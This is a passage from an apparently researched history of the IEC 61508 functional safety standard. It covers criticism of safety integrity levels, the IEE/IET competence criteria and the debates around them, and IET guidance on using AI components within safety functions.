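With only 34 incidents, the true share of control-system failures due to specification could be anywhere from about 29% to 60%, even if the sample were random, and there is no reason to think it was. Choosing one primary cause for each incident also takes judgement. Brazendale himself said the results were not statistically significant, though he pointed to other studies that attributed most software faults to specification.

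FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) reported that about three-fifths of the failures were built in before operation began, but specification, design and installation together account for 22 of the 34, or 65%. The HSE kept the analysis unchanged in its 2003 edition and considered the lessons still valid.

exida credits British studies of accident causes with promoting the idea of a safety lifecycle. *Out of Control* cannot have been where the idea came from, because Bell and Smith had described the lifecycle five years earlier. It supported a decision that the drafters had already made.

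### Do the techniques deliver the failure rate?

The main criticism of IEC 61508 is that it turns a numerical target into a list of techniques without evidence that the techniques meet the target. A target failure probability of 0.002 per demand puts the trip in SIL 2, which calls for certain software techniques. But nobody has shown that software written with them fails on fewer than one demand in 500, or that SIL 3 software fails a tenth as often as SIL 2 software. In his lecture *Safety-Critical Systems*, Thomas (2017) asked whether standards of this kind are "based on sound computer science".

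The HSE had seen the problem early. Brazendale and Lloyd invited comments on their open questions, including how to match a probability of failure to a development method. Brazendale's 1995 paper described the finished scheme but did not answer that question.

Bell gave the defenders' reply in an article from the draft years, now online as the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011). He wrote that it is difficult, and often impossible, to assign a probability to the failure of a complex system that contains software. No method was widely accepted, so engineers had to rely on procedures for designing, writing and maintaining the program. Brazendale added that, because of the danger of a "numbers game", the draft limited the reliability that anyone could claim for a single system to one failure in 100,000 demands.

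The reply is a good reason to require sound procedures, but it does not justify attaching a failure rate to them. A SIL makes sense as a rule that more dangerous functions get more careful work. The evidence does not support reading it as a prediction of how often the software will fail, though the tidy bands in the table encourage people to read it that way.

How much this matters depends on the level. In the tank example, the hardware used 0.0011 of the permitted 0.002, leaving 0.0009 for the software. By the 3/*n* rule, about 3,300 tests would support that figure, few enough for a sceptical customer to ask for them. The strictest target on the scale for continuous use is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, which by the same rule would take more than 300,000 years of testing on one machine. The safety argument there has to rest mostly on the graded techniques, and the evidence that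 they can support it is weakest at that end of the scale.

The standard's supporters have raised more practical complaints. In The 61508 Association's *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world* (2024), the consultant Colin Easton recalled that companies at first left it to their control engineers. Some companies built too much protection and others too little because they chose a SIL without involving their process and mechanical engineers. Easton also linked accidents to poor management of functional safety, including the one at Buncefield in 2005, where a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

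### Enforcement and the third edition

British law requires companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which in general means until any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. Companies do not have to use IEC 61508, but Ladkin wrote that the HSE uses it to measure whether a safety-critical system has met this requirement. A company that uses another method will have to explain more. Process Engineering's *Safety standards* carried the advice that following the standard earned no particular credit but might help persuade the HSE that a company valued best practice.

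Reaching the required safety integrity level does not guarantee legal compliance. If a cheap extra sensor would make an overflow much rarer than once in 5,000 years, an inspector can still ask why the tank does not have one. The HSE is also in a slightly unusual position because its own staff helped write the standard its inspectors apply.

The IEC issued a second edition in 2010 and has nearly finished a third. Voting on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC (2026). The new text has more detailed requirements on competence and clarifies how far the standard covers artificial intelligence. It also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a safety function requires and the "systematic capability" achieved in its development, which should make it harder to mistake a target for proof that the target was met.

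The IEC closed voting on the software part the same day. That part clarifies the requirements for formal methods and adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to the code. The 61508 Association expects the third edition to be available in early 2027.

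## Competence guidance and what passed to the IET

IEC 61508 leaves many decisions to the people who apply it. They have to list the ways the petrol tank could overflow, estimate how often each might happen and decide whether two sensors are really independent. They also have to judge whether the programmers' reasons for departing from the recommended techniques are good enough. Two companies could follow the same clauses with equal care, and one could still overlook the possibility of a broken cable.

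The first edition stated that everyone involved should have suitable training, knowledge, experience and qualifications. According to the HSE's *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), a draft of the second edition turned this recommendation into a requirement. But the standard does not specify how a company should define or assess competence, as Generowicz (2013) noted in *How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment*.

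Mirek Generowicz of I&E Systems, an Australian engineering consultancy, thought that certificates could show only part of an engineer's competence. An exam can show that an engineer is able to calculate a probability of failure, but it cannot easily test whether they can get a complete set of requirements from a customer, inspect code or lead a team. Competence also depends on the setting. The HSE gave the example of a programmer who is competent to write software for car engines but may not know how a computer-controlled suspension fails. Until they learn this, they are not fully competent to write the suspension software, even if they stay in the same industry.

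### The 1999 guidelines

In 1999 the IEE published *Safety, Competency and Commitment*, guidelines for people who work on safety-related systems. According to Safety Systems (2007), the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, the HSE, as regulator, commissioned the guidelines, and the IEE and BCS developed them together. Some later writers, including Generowicz, credit the 1999 edition to the IET, which was not formed until 2006.

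The IET issued a revised edition in 2007 as *Competence Criteria for Safety-Related System Practitioners*. The newsletter described it as rewritten, but Generowicz, whose firm had used the guidelines since 2004, called the changes minor. The structure he described is probably close to the original's.

The criteria cover twelve job functions. Some are technical, such as hazard and risk analysis, software and validation. Others include procurement, independent assessment and the management of safety across a company. Each function consists of tasks and attributes. A software engineer's seven tasks range from interpreting the safety requirements to running the tests. The four attributes are knowledge of the regulations and standards, knowledge of the industry, teamwork and openness.

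An engineer can reach one of three levels in a function: supervised practitioner, practitioner or expert. The general definitions might apply to hazard analysis at the petrol tank as follows. A supervised practitioner, who may never have worked on a safety project, lists possible causes of an overflow, and a more experienced colleague checks the list. A practitioner runs the analysis without detailed supervision. An expert takes responsibility for the whole analysis and knows how earlier systems have failed, so they should ask what happens when a cable breaks even if the company's checklist omits it. If the site's operator wants a new kind of sensor, the expert should be able to work out how that might fail too.

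Some of the detailed criteria separate the levels less clearly. The first task in managing a project's safety is to define what the project covers and how much safety depends on it. A supervised practitioner has to identify the main kinds of information needed and describe how to obtain and evaluate them. A practitioner has to show, with design documents, working notes or minutes, how people collected this information on real projects. The criterion for an expert is the same, so an assessor needs other evidence to distinguish the two levels.

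At I&E Systems, engineers first assessed themselves and claimed particular elements of competence. A qualified assessor then reviewed the evidence, usually documents the engineers had produced at work. The evidence had to be relevant to the technology, reasonably recent, sufficient to cover the criteria and verifiably the engineer's own. The firm replaced the three levels with four of its own. Before a project began, the project's manager checked that everyone had the right competence for their tasks, and supervised staff could not approve documents.

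### From the engineer to the employer

The HSE, the IET and the BCS issued *Managing competence for safety-related systems* in 2007, after two years' work. It covers the system an employer needs for managing competence, in four phases and 15 principles. It took its form from an HSE publication for the railways, though the Club's newsletter also described it as building on the three bodies' earlier work. The guidance contains no competence criteria. Employers can write their own or adopt existing ones, and the IET revised the 1999 guidelines to fit alongside it.

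The HSE concentrated on employers because staff increasingly moved between roles, companies and industries. Managers could no longer assume they knew from long familiarity what their people could do.

If the company that owns the petrol tank adopts the guidance, it lists the work that affects the overfill trip, from writing the specification to testing the valve, and considers what could happen if someone did each job badly. Where safety depends heavily on a person's competence, the company considers how to reduce that dependence. It then groups the jobs into roles, chooses criteria for each role and assesses its staff. Each assessment applies to a particular context and expires after a set period. The company must not give people work they have not been found competent to do, and should empower them to refuse it. These rules offer an engineer under pressure some of the protection that a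 licence might give, but only if the employer follows them.

The guidance includes a sample assessment record for an imaginary engineer, John Smith, who wants to write software for emergency shutdown systems. Smith is an experienced programmer of industrial controllers and can explain the safety checks in a design for a car plant, but the assessor records that he has no specific expertise in shutdown systems. A company might let someone with a small gap like this do the work under closer supervision.

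The guidance also applies to directors, suppliers and managers who mainly make financial decisions. When someone performs badly, the employer should consider both personal failings and other causes, such as commercial pressure to cut corners. The employer should also keep monitoring people who have passed an assessment, because they can slip into bad habits without noticing.

The guidance is not compulsory, but a company that follows it will normally be doing enough to comply with British law, and inspectors may use it as an example of good practice.

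### Employers judging their own staff

Under this system an employer chooses the criteria, appoints the assessor and benefits if its staff pass. A company short of shutdown engineers has a reason to pass John Smith. The guidance includes safeguards. Assessors should be as impartial as possible and have their own competence assessed, and the company should audit the whole system. But the amount of independent assessment depends on the risk, and a company could carry out most of these checks itself.

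This problem came up in July 2014, when the IET was considering another revision of the criteria. Carl Sandom (2014), in *Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners*, asked the members of a system safety mailing list whether such guidelines were needed. Andrew Rae, of the University of York, replied that guidelines without a proper competency scheme would always be "overly vague and general". He thought the IET had never been willing to run such a scheme and should not revise the document unless it was ready to get involved in accreditation.

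Rae also called the three levels unworkable, because a single level cannot describe separate abilities such as performing an analysis, teaching it, reviewing someone else's and buying one as an informed customer. In a second message, he gave the example of an engineer whom one company rates a "practitioner" in a technique. If another company needs someone to read the technique's diagrams and explain its weaknesses, the rating does not show whether the engineer can do that. He added that engineers often cannot qualify for a level without already doing work that requires it. Supervision partly solves this problem, because junior engineers can gain experience while someone else checks their work. It helps would-be experts less, because they must show that they can take overall responsibility.

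Sandom answered that most employers are responsible for the competence of their own safety staff and need guidelines as a starting point. He did not want one organisation to become the "arbiters of safety competence", because that would turn safety engineering into a closed shop. Rae agreed about the danger of a single arbiter, but saw a wide middle ground between that and generic advice. He wanted well-written descriptions of individual competencies that other companies could recognise, and thought some form of accreditation was desirable. Rae had earlier discussed accreditation with the Safety and Reliability Society, which was promoting its own scheme, and Sandom later led the writing of the IET's new code.

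Mike Ellims defended the document more modestly on the same list. He argued that it was flawed but at least existed, and that it helped to convince managers at companies new to safety work that they might need particular skills. He also asked whether anyone knew of a better public alternative.

An engineer posting as tracyinoz compared two recent projects. On one, the customer wanted a process much like the one in the 2007 guidance. A panel scored staff against the project's technical needs, and the regulator asked for separate evidence of competence in design and in testing. On the other, the safety case said only that CVs were available on request. These are only two projects, but they suggest that how thoroughly a company documents competence depends largely on whether someone outside it asks for the evidence. Sandom's argument is a good reason to make employers responsible for competence,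 but a weaker reason to let them be the only people who check it.

### Evidence of use

Nobody appears to have counted how many companies use either document. I&E Systems is the best-documented user of the criteria, but Generowicz wrote in 2013 that they had not yet been widely adopted outside Britain. This is a little surprising, since the criteria predate the main international training certificates in functional safety.

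Other organisations do refer people to them. STFC, which runs national research laboratories, cites both documents in its safety code, and The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* recommends them. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, includes the 2007 guidance among its suggestions for building a competence system. According to tracyinoz, the software part of IEC 61508 also refers to it, which would bring it to engineers' attention worldwide. These references show that the documents became well known among specialists, but they don't show whether companies used them to assess anyone.

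The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) later used the criteria's three levels and recommended them as a starting point for new assessors. An independent safety assessor judges a system's safety separately from the people who design or operate it. Members of the IET, the BCS, the Safety and Reliability Society and the Institution of Mechanical Engineers formed the group. Its framework advises customers to check assessors' claims against CVs, training records and qualifications, and to interview the assessors if necessary. This outside check partly answers the objection about self-assessment. However, the group itself owned the framework, and a disclaimer warns readers not to treat it as the policy of any of the four institutions.

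### What continued after the merger

The competence criteria are the best example of safety work that passed from the IEE to the IET. The IEE published the first edition, and the IET revised and reissued it a year after the merger.

The residential course on safety-critical systems also continued. Bell's career summary is good evidence of this, but it is one lecturer's account and not a record of how the IEE handed the course over.

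The evidence for a functional safety network is weaker. Members of the IET's Safety Technical Professional Network proposed a code of practice on cyber security and safety, according to Banks, in *IET Code of Practice “Cyber Security and Safety”*. A brief from the IET (2017) shows that the safety and cyber security networks developed the proposal together. The IEE may well have had a similar group with some of the same members, but these accounts cover only the IET's work, not the network's origins.

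The IEE had supported the founding of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, and in 2007 the Club's newsletter announced the new competence guidance. The announcement shows that the IET and the Club were still in contact, but it is not evidence that the IET took over a commitment to support the Club.

The IET first published its factfile on computer-based safety-critical systems in 2009 and updated it in December 2013. The ISA Working Group wrote it with the IET's IT Policy Panel. Several of its principles resemble the ideas behind the IEE's earlier work, such as that engineers should treat a computer as part of the wider system, that they should not demand more of it than they can show it achieves, and that everyone involved should be competent for their role. But these ideas were common in the field by then, and the factfile cites no IEE document. The working group knew the 1999 guidelines,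 because it cited them in its framework for assessors. They probably had some influence on the factfile, but it was a new publication.

### The current competence code

The IET went ahead with the revision Sandom had asked about. It consulted engineers in several countries in 2015, and Sandom told ipesearch that the new code should appeal to many industries around the world, because companies now build safety-related systems from parts made in different countries. The IET published the 138-page *Code of Practice* (2016) on competence for safety-related systems practitioners on 12 December 2016.

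The code combines the two earlier approaches. The IET's *Competence criteria for safety related systems* (2016), a talk on the draft, covered both criteria for individuals, as in the 1999 guidelines, and a management system for employers, as in the 2007 guidance. The IET had now committed itself further than Rae expected. But the code still helps companies to assess their own staff, and it did not create the accreditation that Rae wanted.

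### Guidance on artificial intelligence

Conventional safety engineering depends on tracing a program's behaviour back to its requirements. In the overfill trip, an engineer can point to the line of code that closes the valve when the reading is zero. If the company trained an AI model on past sensor readings, there would be no such line to inspect. The model's behaviour would depend on its training data, and if those data included no readings from a broken cable, it would be hard to predict how the model would respond to one.

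*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024) addresses this problem for non-specialist senior managers. The IET's Engineering Safety Policy Panel set up the working group that wrote it, with funding from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Two years earlier, the panel had produced a forerunner, *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, which Ladkin circulated in *IET Flyer on AI and Functional Safety* (2022). Both are organised around ten "pillars", including data, security, human factors and algorithmic behaviour. The 2024 guidance matches the pillars to the stages of the IEC 61508 safety lifecycle.

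One of its main suggestions is to surround an AI component with simpler, predictable protection. For instance, an AI model could control how the tank is filled, while a conventional trip could still shut the valve. The model might still make the plant less safe by causing more demands on the trip. If it caused one demand a year instead of one every ten years, the same trip would let the tank overflow ten times as often.

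The guidance applies the existing competence requirements of IEC 61508 to AI. People need to understand AI, functional safety, security and the place where the system will operate, and employers should verify that they do. The working group warned that safety engineers and AI specialists rarely have experience of each other's fields. It also suggested that there may be a case for setting competence criteria for an AI assistant, and regularly testing its accuracy, when it does a job that would require a human to pass a competence test. As with an exam for engineers, good results on familiar questions would not guarantee sound behaviour in an unfamiliar situation.

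The document explicitly draws on IEC 61508, but its link to the IEE's competence work is indirect. Its reference list omits the 1999 guidelines, the 2007 guidance and the 2016 code. For competence schemes it cites the IET's code on cyber security and safety, but it describes such schemes in almost the same words the IET uses to advertise its competence code, so it was probably written with knowledge of that code. It is also more cautious about the law than the HSE was in 2007, and warns that following its guidance alone might not be enough to comply.

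International standards for AI in safety functions are still at an early stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools used to develop safety functions. As a technical report, it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements that a company could claim to meet. Its successor, TS 22440, is intended to turn this material into preliminary requirements, though as a technical specification it will not be a full international standard. ISO and the IEC approved work on it in September 2023 and planned to publish it in 2026.
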